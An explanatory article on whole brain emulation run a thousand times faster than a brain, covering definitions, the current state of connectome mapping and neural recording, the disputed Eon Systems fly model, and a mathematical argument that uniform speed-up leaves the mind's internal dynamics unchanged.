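# Whole brain emulation at high speed: how an uploaded mind might behave when run a thousand times faster than a brain

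## What it means to run an emulated brain a thousand times faster

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a mind into a computer. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run it on suitable hardware. A faithful enough model would behave essentially as the original did, with that person's memories, habits and skills. People also call the process uploading and its product an upload.

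Chemistry keeps a living brain running at a roughly fixed speed. An emulation's speed depends on its computer, so it might run slower or faster than the brain it copies. On a fast enough computer, it might go through a thousand seconds of mental life in one second of real time. People who write about uploading have disagreed for decades about whether the emulated person would stay sane and coherent at that speed, partly because they have meant different things by "emulation", "faster" and "unstable".

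### Copying the causes as well as the behaviour

The usual definitions come from *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by the Oxford researchers Sandberg and Bostrom. The paper borrows the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means reproducing the workings of one machine inside another, as when a laptop runs an old console's games. In the paper's usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal chain of causes, at some suitable level of description.

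They give a formal version too. Describe a system by its state x(t), which changes from one tick to the next by a rule f that takes in the present state and the current input I:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

The system's output is a function of its state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X and rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs to within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same as the first system's rule, f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. The variable t counts time steps, and the definition doesn't fix how long a step lasts in real time. Sandberg and Bostrom also allow for this in their informal definition, in which a successful emulation gives the same behaviour and results as the original, "possibly with a speed difference".

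*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulating a person's brain from imitating their behavior, using the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can pick up the writer's style and opinions and do well on anything close to what the diary covers. If someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, because the diary holds too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

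Running the diary model a thousand times faster would reveal nothing about how the diarist would cope at that speed, because the model leaves out whatever in her might break down under isolation or wear out over centuries.

How much detail an emulation needs is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom polled experts at a 2007 workshop, and most answers fell between a network of spiking cells and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside them. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it copies, but their definition doesn't specify how accurate the model must be.

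An emulation also doesn't have to repeat everything its original does. Even three connected neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow until two nearly identical starts lead to very different outcomes, and the brain very plausibly contains such dynamics. But living brains are also noisy, and people think well despite the noise. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done. By that standard, two copies of one person, started at the same moment, could soon be thinking different thoughts without either malfunctioning.

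### The parts that have to speed up

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other cells and, when its voltage crosses a threshold, fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In the recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues cite, human neurons often average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, and more during a task. Spikes pass from cell to cell at synapses, junctions where a spike in one neuron raises or lowers the voltage of the next. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses.

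Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear with use, and this plasticity underlies learning and memory. Chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, change how whole networks behave and affect mood and wakefulness.

These processes run on very different timescales. The channels that let charge through a neuron's membrane open in about a tenth of a millisecond. Some synapses change strength according to which of two neurons fired first, with a precision finer than five milliseconds. Lasting changes at synapses take minutes to hours, and the branches where a neuron receives signals grow and retract over months. A speed-up has to shorten all of these by the same factor, because running the spikes a thousand times faster while the learning rules stayed at their old pace would produce a different brain.

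A computer advances the model in small time steps because it cannot follow continuous change. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest steps of about 0.1 milliseconds for models that do not follow individual ion channels in detail, which means 10,000 updates per simulated second.

### Two clocks

Wall-clock time is time in the outside world. Model time is the time that passes inside the emulation, measured in simulated seconds. The speed-up factor is model time divided by wall-clock time, so a factor of 1,000 means that a thousand simulated seconds pass in each outside second. Engineers often quote the inverse, the real-time factor, which in that case is 0.001. Large simulations have often run much slower than real time. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2006 model of 22 million neurons that took 5,942 seconds on an IBM supercomputer to simulate one second of neural activity, a speed-up factor of roughly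 0.00017.

| Outside time | Model time at a speed-up factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 16 minutes 40 seconds |
| 1 minute | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 1 hour | about 42 days |
| 1 day | about 2.7 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years |

Going the other way, eight hours of simulated sleep would take 29 seconds, and a forty-year career would be over in about two weeks.

At this speed, each time step still covers 0.1 milliseconds of model time, but the computer must complete 10 million steps per second of real time, which leaves 100 nanoseconds for each. A programmer could also speed up the emulation by using longer time steps, but that would change the calculation itself as well as its speed.

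The table counts simulated seconds, which may not match felt duration, or how long an experience seems to last to whoever has it. Even at ordinary brain speed, an hour in a waiting room feels longer than an hour at a party.

The effects of running a brain faster also depend on what else speeds up. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a working system as three linked programs, one each for the brain, a body and the surroundings. They form a closed loop, in which the emulation's actions change what it senses next. If all three speed up by the same factor (uniform scaling), nothing inside the loop lags behind anything else. But if the emulation has to steer a robot or talk to a living person, that part of the loop keeps its ordinary pace, and a response that takes one second to arrive comes after more than a quarter of an hour of model time. An argument that works for a uniformly scaled, closed system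 may therefore fail for an emulation connected to the outside world.

### Where the question comes from

The economist Robin Hanson raised many of these issues in a 1994 article for the magazine Extropy. He supposed that uploads could run many times faster than brains and worked through an example at about 260 times. He also thought that an upload with no connection to the world "would likely go crazy or attempt suicide", and he expected the same of crude copies that got details wrong, such as the hormonal control of emotion. Neither danger has much to do with speed. He also wrote that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, uploads might go mad in some unknown way or just become less and less able to learn. Speed matters indirectly here, because a fast upload would accumulate that much experience while the people who made it were still alive.

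Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy that runs on such minds, which he calls ems. He assumes that ems can run at different speeds and bases his economic analysis on that assumption. He calls an em that runs at a thousand times human speed a "kilo-em" and takes this to be the typical speed. Since about 2011, people on internet forums have argued over whether a mind so much faster than its surroundings would go mad from waiting.

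### Four things "unstable" can mean

The most obvious of these is numerical error. Suppose a voltage v decays towards rest with a time constant τ, so that dv/dt = −v/τ. The simplest way to compute this is to multiply v by (1 − Δt/τ) at every time step Δt. If τ is 1 millisecond and the step is 0.1 milliseconds, the multiplier is 0.9 and the voltage decays roughly as it should. If the step is 2.5 milliseconds, the multiplier is −1.5, so the voltage changes sign and grows at each update until its values are absurd. Nothing in a brain corresponds to this. The equations for spikes are especially prone to this instability because they combine very fast changes with slow ones. Even a stable calculation can distort the timing of spikes by rounding each one to the nearest step. Running the emulation faster adds to these errors only if someone lengthens the steps, or makes some other approximation,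 to save computing.

An emulated network can become unstable even when its arithmetic is correct. The modelled neurons fall silent, excite one another without limit, or lock into a rhythm like a seizure. The cause is usually a slightly wrong setting, such as excitatory synapses that are a little too strong or inhibition that arrives a little late. Living brains also become unstable in epilepsy. High speed could cause instability if the hardware shortened some delays by a factor of a thousand and others by less. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success addresses stability at one of its lower levels, where the model should settle into recognisable brain states, such as waking or slow-wave sleep.

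People who ask whether a fast upload would go mad mostly mean a mental breakdown, in which the mind loses coherent thought or stable mood even though its simulation is running as designed. A person's neurons obey the same physics during a psychotic episode as before it, and a faithful emulation would inherit whatever weaknesses the original had. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work from the 1960s in which people deprived of sensation or movement showed intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. At a thousandfold speed-up, three days of model time pass in a little over four minutes. If an operator left such an emulation alone with nothing to see or do for a quarter of an hour, more than ten days of model time would pass.

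Drift is slower, and there may be no moment at which anything goes wrong. Memory, skill, values and personality change a little each year. The mind is coherent every day, but after three subjective centuries, which take less than four months at a factor of 1,000, it has little in common with the mind that was scanned. Hanson expects ems to grow inflexible within a few subjective centuries, as he thinks complex adaptive systems generally do, and then to retire because younger ems outcompete them. Whether drift counts as a failure depends on what the emulation is for. We don't usually think of a woman of sixty as a failed version of herself at twenty, but a family that wanted to keep one particular person might consider drift a failure.

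From outside, the four can be hard to tell apart. Confused speech could come from any of them, or from a poor copy. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an emulation without plasticity would be "a severely confused mind", unable to form new long-term memories. Slowing it to the ordinary pace would not help. The fruit-fly model that Eon Systems showed in March 2026 has 139,255 neurons but no plasticity, so it cannot form a memory, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). One check would be to rerun the emulation at ordinary speed, with the same inputs at the same moments of model time. If it failed in the same way, speed would not be the cause.

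### Why all the evidence is indirect

Nobody can do that check on a person, because nobody has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work on both mouse and human brains as being at the proof-of-concept stage. Any claim about a person running a thousand times faster therefore rests on indirect evidence.

Some of the evidence is mathematical and concerns what must follow if every process speeds up by the same factor. Some comes from electronic circuits that imitate neurons and already run faster than biological ones, though these circuits are far too small to have moods. Engineering estimates bear on whether a model the size of a human brain could reach such speeds. Biologists have warmed and cooled the nervous systems of living animals, which changes the speed of their neurons, but only modestly and unevenly. The rest comes from studies of how people cope with delayed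 responses, what isolation does to them, and how their memory and personality change over decades. Only these last studies observe human minds directly, and all of those minds ran at ordinary speed.

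## How far brain emulation has come

Researchers have complete wiring maps of a few small animals, mainly worms and fruit flies, but nobody has yet turned one into a model that does everything the animal does. They don't have complete maps for mice or people, so the largest models of those brains rely heavily on guesses about which neurons connect to which.

Schons's 2026 article *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion to the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, lists three things that an emulation needs: recordings of neurons at work, a map of the wiring, and a mathematical model that combines the two. The model's equations contain adjustable numbers, such as how quickly a neuron recovers after a spike or how strongly it drives the next cell. Even a single model neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these numbers. Schons attributes the difficulty of emulating even small animals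 to a lack of data for setting the numbers correctly. Computing power isn't the obstacle for these animals, since one chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons and a worm has about 300.

### Mapping the wiring

To map every synapse, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one, and people must find and correct these errors. According to Schons, this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches.

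The first worm connectome appeared in 1986. An international consortium published the largest complete connectome so far, that of a male fruit fly, in September 2026. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that it contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. It is also the first map to join a fly's brain to its nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord, through an intact neck, so researchers can now follow a signal from the eye to the leg.

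Another fly map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that the map contains many local circuits that together coordinate behaviour, which challenges the idea that the brain controls everything centrally. If that is right, a model of the brain alone lacks part of the fly's control system.

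Work on mammal brains is far behind. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues list is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece is about the same size, less than a millionth of a human brain. It contains roughly 16,000 neurons, and proofreaders had finished 104 of them.

Estimates for mapping a whole mouse brain differ widely. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, expected it to take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough, because of three recent advances. Laboratories can use a polymer to swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, which lets them trace neurons with cheaper light microscopes. The non-profit E11 Bio labels each neuron with its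 own combination of proteins, which makes neighbouring cells easier to tell apart. Google's tracing software PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, in which six researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research discuss emulation, gives a more cautious estimate of 10 to 15 years.

The cost of mapping each neuron has to fall a long way. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. To map a whole brain for a billion dollars, the complete process would have to cost about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human.

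Even a perfect wiring map made by electron microscopy would leave out most of the brain's chemistry. The images show where two neurons meet but reveal little about the receptors at the junction or the channels in the membrane, which help determine how strongly one cell affects the other. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue before imaging it, can show more of this chemistry because researchers can stain the tissue for particular proteins.

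### Recording neurons at work

Neural activity has to be recorded in a live brain, unlike a wiring map, which comes from a dead one. The most common way to record many neurons at once is calcium imaging. Researchers engineer an animal's neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, and they film the glow through a microscope. They usually capture only 1 to 30 frames a second, too few to detect individual spikes in many types of neuron. Implanted electrodes time each spike to within a millisecond, but they record a few thousand neurons at most.

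Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. Zanichelli and colleagues put the best results at about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish, which are transparent, and about half the neurons in the worm. These recordings last minutes to hours, often with the animal's head held still. In *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (June 2026), Hamilton reported that one of the world's leading brain research centres was shifting from fruit flies to *Danionella*, a tiny transparent fish whose brain and body researchers can watch with fluorescent proteins.

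Microscopes can record about a million neurons in a mouse brain some 20 times a second, which gives about 20 million readings a second. Schons calculates that recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion readings a second for a mouse brain and more than 17 trillion for a human brain. Light doesn't reach the deeper neurons, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

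One proposed approach is to learn how structure relates to activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then infer a mammal's neural activity from its wiring and chemistry. Schons calls this approach speculative. A human emulation would probably depend on it, because nobody could check most of the neurons directly.

The best data for learning that relation would come from a single animal. A group from Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia research campus in Virginia recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish during behavioural tasks and then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Schons expected the fish's connectome to be ready in 2026. The project had cost more than $10 million since 2019.

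### Worms

The roundworm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to emulate, because it has only 302 neurons and researchers have had its wiring diagram for four decades. The most advanced model is BAAIWorm, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented in 2024. It links detailed models of 136 neurons to a simulated body in simulated fluid, so the worm's movements change what it senses. The model reproduces basic crawling, but it can't learn and doesn't copy any individual worm. It includes fewer than half of the animal's neurons, well short of the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a "whole brain" model.

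Sceptics often point out, reasonably, that a complete map of the worm's 302 neurons has existed for forty years and nobody has yet built a working copy. A map of the human brain's 86 billion neurons may therefore not be much use by itself. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at the McGovern Institute who is trying to build a digital worm brain, concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

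Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record. As it crawls, its head swings by nearly twice its width every second, and its body bends into shapes that no current software can follow. Researchers capture less than a third of its neurons when it moves freely. On this account, attempts to emulate the worm have failed for lack of measurements, which does not undermine the basic idea of emulation. Deng and Schons largely agree about which measurements are missing, though, and far more of them are missing for the human brain.

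### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

The best-known model of a whole fly brain came from Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley in 2024. It uses one of the simplest descriptions of a neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Each neuron's voltage v leaks back towards rest when nothing happens. When neuron i fires, it pushes the voltage of each neuron j that it contacts up or down. Leaving out some detail about timing, the size of the push is

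w × sᵢ × nᵢⱼ

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from i to j in the connectome, sᵢ is +1 if neuron i excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them, and w is one constant for the whole brain. If neuron j's voltage v crosses a threshold, neuron j fires too, and v resets.

Shiu and colleagues fed simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread. The neurons that became active, and their firing rates, matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model also reproduced a grooming circuit. It is impressive that so little information was enough. But as Schons points out, most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and the model didn't fly, court or learn.

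On 8 March 2026, Andregg announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that the company Eon Systems had connected this brain model to a physics simulation of a fly's body. He gave the fly's "behavior accuracy" as 91%. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly more modestly, as a work in progress and a first step towards showing how a brain model could control a virtual body. It also credited the outside research the project used.

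In *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston asked how the brain model could have controlled the body, since the model seemed to have no nerve cord. He also asked whether the model showed known signs of working memory, such as the patch of activity that moves around a ring of neurons as a real fly tracks its heading.

The most damaging objection comes from the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga. In The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, he notes that Eon fitted the pieces together with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. He says that with enough of this training, any random network attached to the same body might walk. The video of a walking fly would then be evidence about the training and the body, but not much about the connectome. Eon could test this by scrambling the connections, training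 the system again in the same way and comparing the two flies. Turaga said Eon hadn't published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its fly was more accurate than a random network.

Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that the fly was not a full copy and saying he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and leads the Brain Preservation Foundation, had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, another Eon adviser, reposted Hayworth's comment.

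Carboncopies, a foundation that supports emulation research, argues that researchers should check whether a model's neurons show known biological patterns, such as the rhythms that drive walking, rather than test its behaviour. This follows from the definition of emulation as a copy of the internal causes of behaviour. Such checks would matter even more for a human emulation, since a system could produce calm, fluent speech for reasons that have little to do with the original person's mind.

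### Mice and people

For a long time, detailed models of the mouse brain covered only parts of it. Schons mentions a model of a column of the visual cortex with 50,000 neurons, while the Allen Institute, a brain research organisation in Seattle, puts the number at 230,000. The smaller figure probably counts only the detailed core of the same model.

In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners simulated an entire mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model had about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and Fugaku took about 32 seconds to compute one second of activity. Because nobody has mapped a mouse cortex synapse by synapse, the team generated most of the wiring from statistics about which types of cell tend to connect. The simulation therefore has the general structure of a mouse cortex but none of the particular connections that a mouse acquires over its life.

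In 2024, Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai ran what is still the largest model by neuron count. It contained 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain, and needed about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so simulating about five minutes took about ten hours.

The wiring came from an MRI scan of one author's brain. MRI can show roughly which regions connect but not individual neurons, so the researchers had to guess the cell-to-cell connections. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few. The project showed that a computer can keep track of that many neurons at once, but the simulation couldn't have contained any of the author's memories.

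Other projects, called "digital twins", have a different aim. *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (Bai, 2025) describes an AI model trained on recordings of the mouse visual cortex to predict how neurons there respond to images. On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a human version. According to *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. The article also reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible and how useful the result would be.

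The Stanford recordings combine MRI, which locates activity to about a millimetre, with magnetic sensors that time it to about a millisecond. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains thousands of neurons. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model fitted to both kinds of recording and to the person's behaviour will reveal finer detail than either recording contains. This hypothesis is hard to confirm because many different arrangements of neurons could produce the same averaged signal. Even if the project succeeds, the result, like the language model trained on a diary, will be a simulation rather than an emulation.

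### Why most models can't form memories

Schons says any serious emulation should include the wiring, realistic neural activity, plasticity, and other influences such as hormones and non-neuronal cells. No existing model has all four, and plasticity is usually missing.

In the fly model, the number of synapses nᵢⱼ stays fixed throughout a simulation. Only the voltages change, and each decays within a fraction of a second once its input stops. Loops of neurons can sustain some activity for longer, as the fly's heading cells do, and a fixed network could in principle hold a thought this way. It would lose the thought when the activity faded and learn nothing from it, because its synapses don't change.

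A modeller could add a learning rule. A common one strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is reversed. If the gap between the two spikes is Δt, the change is

+A₁ e^(−Δt/τ₁) when the sender fires first

−A₂ e^(−Δt/τ₂) when the receiver fires first

The four constants differ between types of synapse, and chemicals such as dopamine can alter them. Sleep and stress also affect which changes last. A connectome shows none of this, because it records one dead brain at a single moment. To measure how synapses change over days, researchers would have to examine the same ones repeatedly in a working animal, but the imaging methods sharp enough to map every synapse destroy the tissue. Researchers have rules for synaptic change that fit experiments on small groups of cells, but nobody knows whether those rules hold in a whole,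 working brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues set a high standard for emulation. They require at least "full dynamic plasticity", which includes growing and removing connections. They also grade models by how long they can learn, from seconds to days to years.

Suppose that engineers copied a woman's brain perfectly, except that the copy's connections were fixed, and ran it for a thousand simulated years. She could never remember the previous day. She also couldn't grow bored over decades or slowly change her values, because no experience would have a lasting effect on her brain. The run could still expose numerical errors or seizure-like activity, and perhaps some short-term effects of isolation. But her seeming sane in the last year would be almost no evidence that a woman who remembered the whole millennium would stay sane.

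Adding plasticity would make the experiment relevant but much harder to check. The recordings Zanichelli and colleagues collected are all at least a hundred to a thousand times shorter than the animal's life. A model with slightly wrong learning rules could match them all, and its errors might show only after years of model time.

### Costs and dates

Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, in three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that works, he thinks the first convincing mouse emulation might cost around a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s. A human emulation might follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten years longer, and the human brain could take 20 to 50 years longer.

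The human figure depends on equipment getting much cheaper. Extrapolating from the mouse, Schons estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about a hundred billion dollars at current prices, which is more than he allows for the entire emulation. He doesn't expect AI to shorten the schedule dramatically. It can take over proofreading, but much of the remaining work is cutting, staining and imaging tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can go.

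The Allen Institute also gives three to eight years for the fish and the fly, and a few decades for a human. But its article is about the same 2025 report, which one of the institute's investigators co-wrote, so it isn't independent support.

Neuroscientists in general are less hopeful. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston et al., 2025) surveyed 312 of them, including some memory specialists. About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections rather than in finer molecular detail. Asked how likely it is that the structure of a preserved brain could in theory be enough to create an emulation, they gave a median answer of about 40%, with wide disagreement. Their median dates for a successful emulation were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human.

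Schons hopes to see an emulated fly brain by the mid-2030s, about a decade before the surveyed neuroscientists expect a worm brain to be emulated. Part of the gap may arise because his dates assume large, well-organised funding. His estimate also draws on dozens of conversations with experts, many of whom presumably work on the problem. They know the methods best, but they are also the most likely to expect them to succeed. The survey's weakness is that few of its respondents will have thought hard about what an emulation requires.

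Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for brain mapping at the McGovern Institute, says the field has no consensus on what would count as a good enough emulation, or even a list of all the circuits in the human brain. His colleague Ila Fiete thinks transferring consciousness could be possible. But she says the promising results so far come from circuits whose function researchers already understood, and they lack that knowledge for most of the brain.

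Other McGovern researchers doubt that a working emulation would be a person, or have a life worth wanting. Caitlin Lienkaemper accepts that a detailed simulation might be conscious, but says no theory is complete enough to make measurements of consciousness trustworthy. She also considers her body as much a part of herself as her thoughts. Alan Jasanoff asks what would give a digital existence any satisfaction or purpose. This is also a practical question for a fast emulation, because someone would have to provide it with a thousand years of activity for every year outside.

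Schons's dates are for generic human emulations. He expects the first ones to combine data from many brains, because no single brain will provide enough. An emulation that kept one person's memories and personality would need a further advance, and he gives no date for it.

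## The argument that speed alone changes nothing inside the mind

If every process in an emulated brain, its body and its surroundings runs a thousand times faster, the timing of these processes relative to one another stays the same. The emulated person has the same thoughts in the same order, and no clock inside the simulation shows anything unusual. This is the main reason to think that a fast emulation need not be less stable than a slow one. The argument is short and mathematically sound, but it depends on conditions that engineers could easily break.

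### Changing the speed of an equation

Let x stand for the complete state of the brain at one moment, including every voltage, synaptic strength and hormone level. Let u(t) be the input that reaches the brain at time t, such as signals from the eyes. The brain then follows an equation of the form

dx/dt = f(x, u(t))

The rule f gives the rate at which the state changes, based on the present state and input. For any reasonable f, a starting state and a record of inputs determine a single history x(t).

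Now suppose that the emulation runs k times faster than life. After s seconds of wall-clock time, ks seconds of model time have passed. The fast emulation's state, y(s), should therefore be the state that the ordinary one reaches at time ks, so that y(s) = x(ks). By the chain rule,

dy/ds = k f(y, u(ks))

If engineers multiply every rate of change in an emulation by k and deliver its input k times faster, the emulation passes through the same states in the same order but spends 1/k as long in each.

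Signals take time to travel along nerve fibres, so a neuron's behaviour may depend on what another neuron did several milliseconds ago. Those delays also have to shrink by a factor of k. The noise term in the equation has to grow by a factor of √k instead of k, because random fluctuations partly cancel out and their total effect grows with the square root of time. A program that draws its random numbers once per time step makes this adjustment automatically.

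### One neuron at two speeds

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which Shiu and colleagues used in their fly model, makes a good test case. Suppose that a steady input pushes the neuron's voltage v towards 20 millivolts above rest, and that the neuron fires and resets to zero when v reaches 15. Its time constant τ is 20 milliseconds:

dv/dt = (20 − v)/τ

The voltage starts at zero and reaches 15 after τ × ln 4, or about 27.7 milliseconds, so the neuron fires 36 times in a simulated second. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, τ is 20 microseconds and the neuron takes 27.7 microseconds to fire. It fires 36 times in a millisecond of wall-clock time, which is still 36 times per simulated second.

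A digital program makes the point even more directly. With time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the program repeats one line:

new v = v + 0.005 × (20 − v)

The number 0.005 is the time step divided by τ, and the line does not include wall-clock time. The neuron first fires on the 277th update, and a simulated second takes 10,000 updates, whether the computer is slow or fast. A fast computer would have to pause between updates to run the program in real time.

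### Processes that stay behind

Many neurons can't fire again for a couple of milliseconds after each spike. With a pause of 2 milliseconds, the neuron above would fire about 34 times a second. If engineers sped up the voltage changes a thousandfold but left the pause at 2 milliseconds of wall-clock time, each pause would last two seconds of model time. The neuron would then fire about once every two seconds of model time, and a brain made of such neurons would barely work.

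Slower processes could cause less obvious trouble. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which the dopamine from a single release fades by half in about 100 milliseconds. If dopamine kept that pace in wall-clock time, it would take 100 seconds of model time to fade by half. Dopamine helps determine which synapses change after a reward, so the emulation might learn from whatever it did in the following minute or two. If the changes that fix a memory kept their old pace, those that take an hour in a brain would take 42 days of model time. If the sleep cycle followed the sun outside, a sixteen-hour day would keep the emulation awake for almost two years of model time.

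These failures would occur in a fully simulated brain only if engineers made a mistake, because the natural approach is to run every process on model time. But engineers might leave out a slow process altogether. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation that only had to work faithfully for a few days could probably do without the growth of new neurons, which takes more than a week. At 1,000 times the speed of a brain, a week of model time passes in about ten minutes.

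### Input at the wrong speed

The derivation also requires input to arrive k times faster. Input that arrives at ordinary speed is stretched by a factor of k for the emulation. When k is 1,000, a half-second word lasts more than eight minutes of model time, and a 60-frame-per-second screen changes once every 17 seconds.

The stretching also changes how the brain responds to input. People hear sounds between roughly 20 and 20,000 vibrations a second. Through a live microphone, a fast emulation would receive these sounds at 0.02 to 20 vibrations per simulated second, so nearly all of them would fall below the range of hearing. The single neuron does not fire in response to a 10-millisecond pulse, because the pulse ends before the voltage reaches the threshold, but it fires 360 times when the same pulse lasts ten seconds of model time.

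Recorded input avoids the problem, though it doesn't allow live conversation. An operator could record an hour of speech and play it back in 3.6 seconds, and the emulation would hear it at normal speed.

### Shortcuts that change the calculation

Engineers who want more speed than their computer can deliver may simplify the calculation. The fast emulation then follows a different rule f, and the derivation no longer applies to it. The single neuron shows how much difference some common shortcuts can make:

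| Calculation | Spikes per simulated second |
|---|---|
| Full calculation, 0.1-millisecond steps | 36 |
| 1-millisecond steps | 35 |
| 5-millisecond steps | 40 |
| Voltage stored in 8 bits | 0 |
| One in ten incoming spikes lost | 27 |
| One in four incoming spikes lost | 0 |

Longer steps reduce the number of updates, but the neuron can fire only at the end of a step, and each update assumes that the voltage changes at a constant rate during it. The two resulting errors have opposite effects on the spike count here. Slightly longer steps produce too few spikes, and much longer ones produce too many.

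More surprisingly, the neuron never leaves rest with 8 bits. Eight bits can represent 256 values, so over a range of 100 millivolts the values are about 0.4 millivolts apart, which is small compared with the neuron's threshold of 15 millivolts. But the first update should raise the voltage by only 0.1 millivolts, so the computer rounds it back to zero, and the same thing happens at every update. With 16 bits the values are 1.5 microvolts apart, and the neuron fires almost exactly when it should. Sandberg and Bostrom note that the background noise in recordings of brain tissue is tens of microvolts, and they argue that engineers can fairly easily make rounding errors smaller than the brain's own noise. The example suggests that engineers should also compare the rounding error with the voltage change in a single step, which gets smaller as the steps get shorter.

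A computer made of many chips may also lose spikes if its internal network can't carry them all. If the neuron's steady input is the sum of many small incoming spikes, then when a tenth of them are lost, the voltage the neuron is heading for drops from 20 to 18 millivolts and its output falls by a quarter. Losing a quarter of the incoming spikes silences it. In a whole brain, feedback between neurons might correct such errors or make them worse.

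None of these problems comes from speed itself, so engineers could look for them by comparing a shortened calculation with a full one, even if the full one ran slowly.

### Myers and his critics

In July 2012 the blogger Chris Hallquist published a favourable post about uploading. The biologist P. Z. Myers attacked it in *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012). Most of his reply was about scanning. Myers had prepared tiny zebrafish brains for electron microscopes, and he didn't believe anyone could preserve a human brain in enough detail to copy it.

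Myers also rejected the idea that a software mind could run faster on faster hardware. Nerve fibres differ in their electrical properties, synapses weaken with use, and some cells respond to the phase difference between two inputs, or how far one rhythm lags behind the other. He mocked the suggestion that engineers could speed all this up by turning a dial.

Speeding up every part of the simulation equally preserves the timing relations that worried him. Suppose a cell responds when one rhythm lags another by a quarter of a cycle. If each cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, the lag is 2.5 milliseconds. At a thousand times the speed, the cycle lasts 10 microseconds and the lag 2.5 microseconds, which is still a quarter of a cycle. A commenter called Andrew G., who had no particular sympathy for uploading, made the general point that the interactions between the parts are inside the simulation, so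 they speed up with it.

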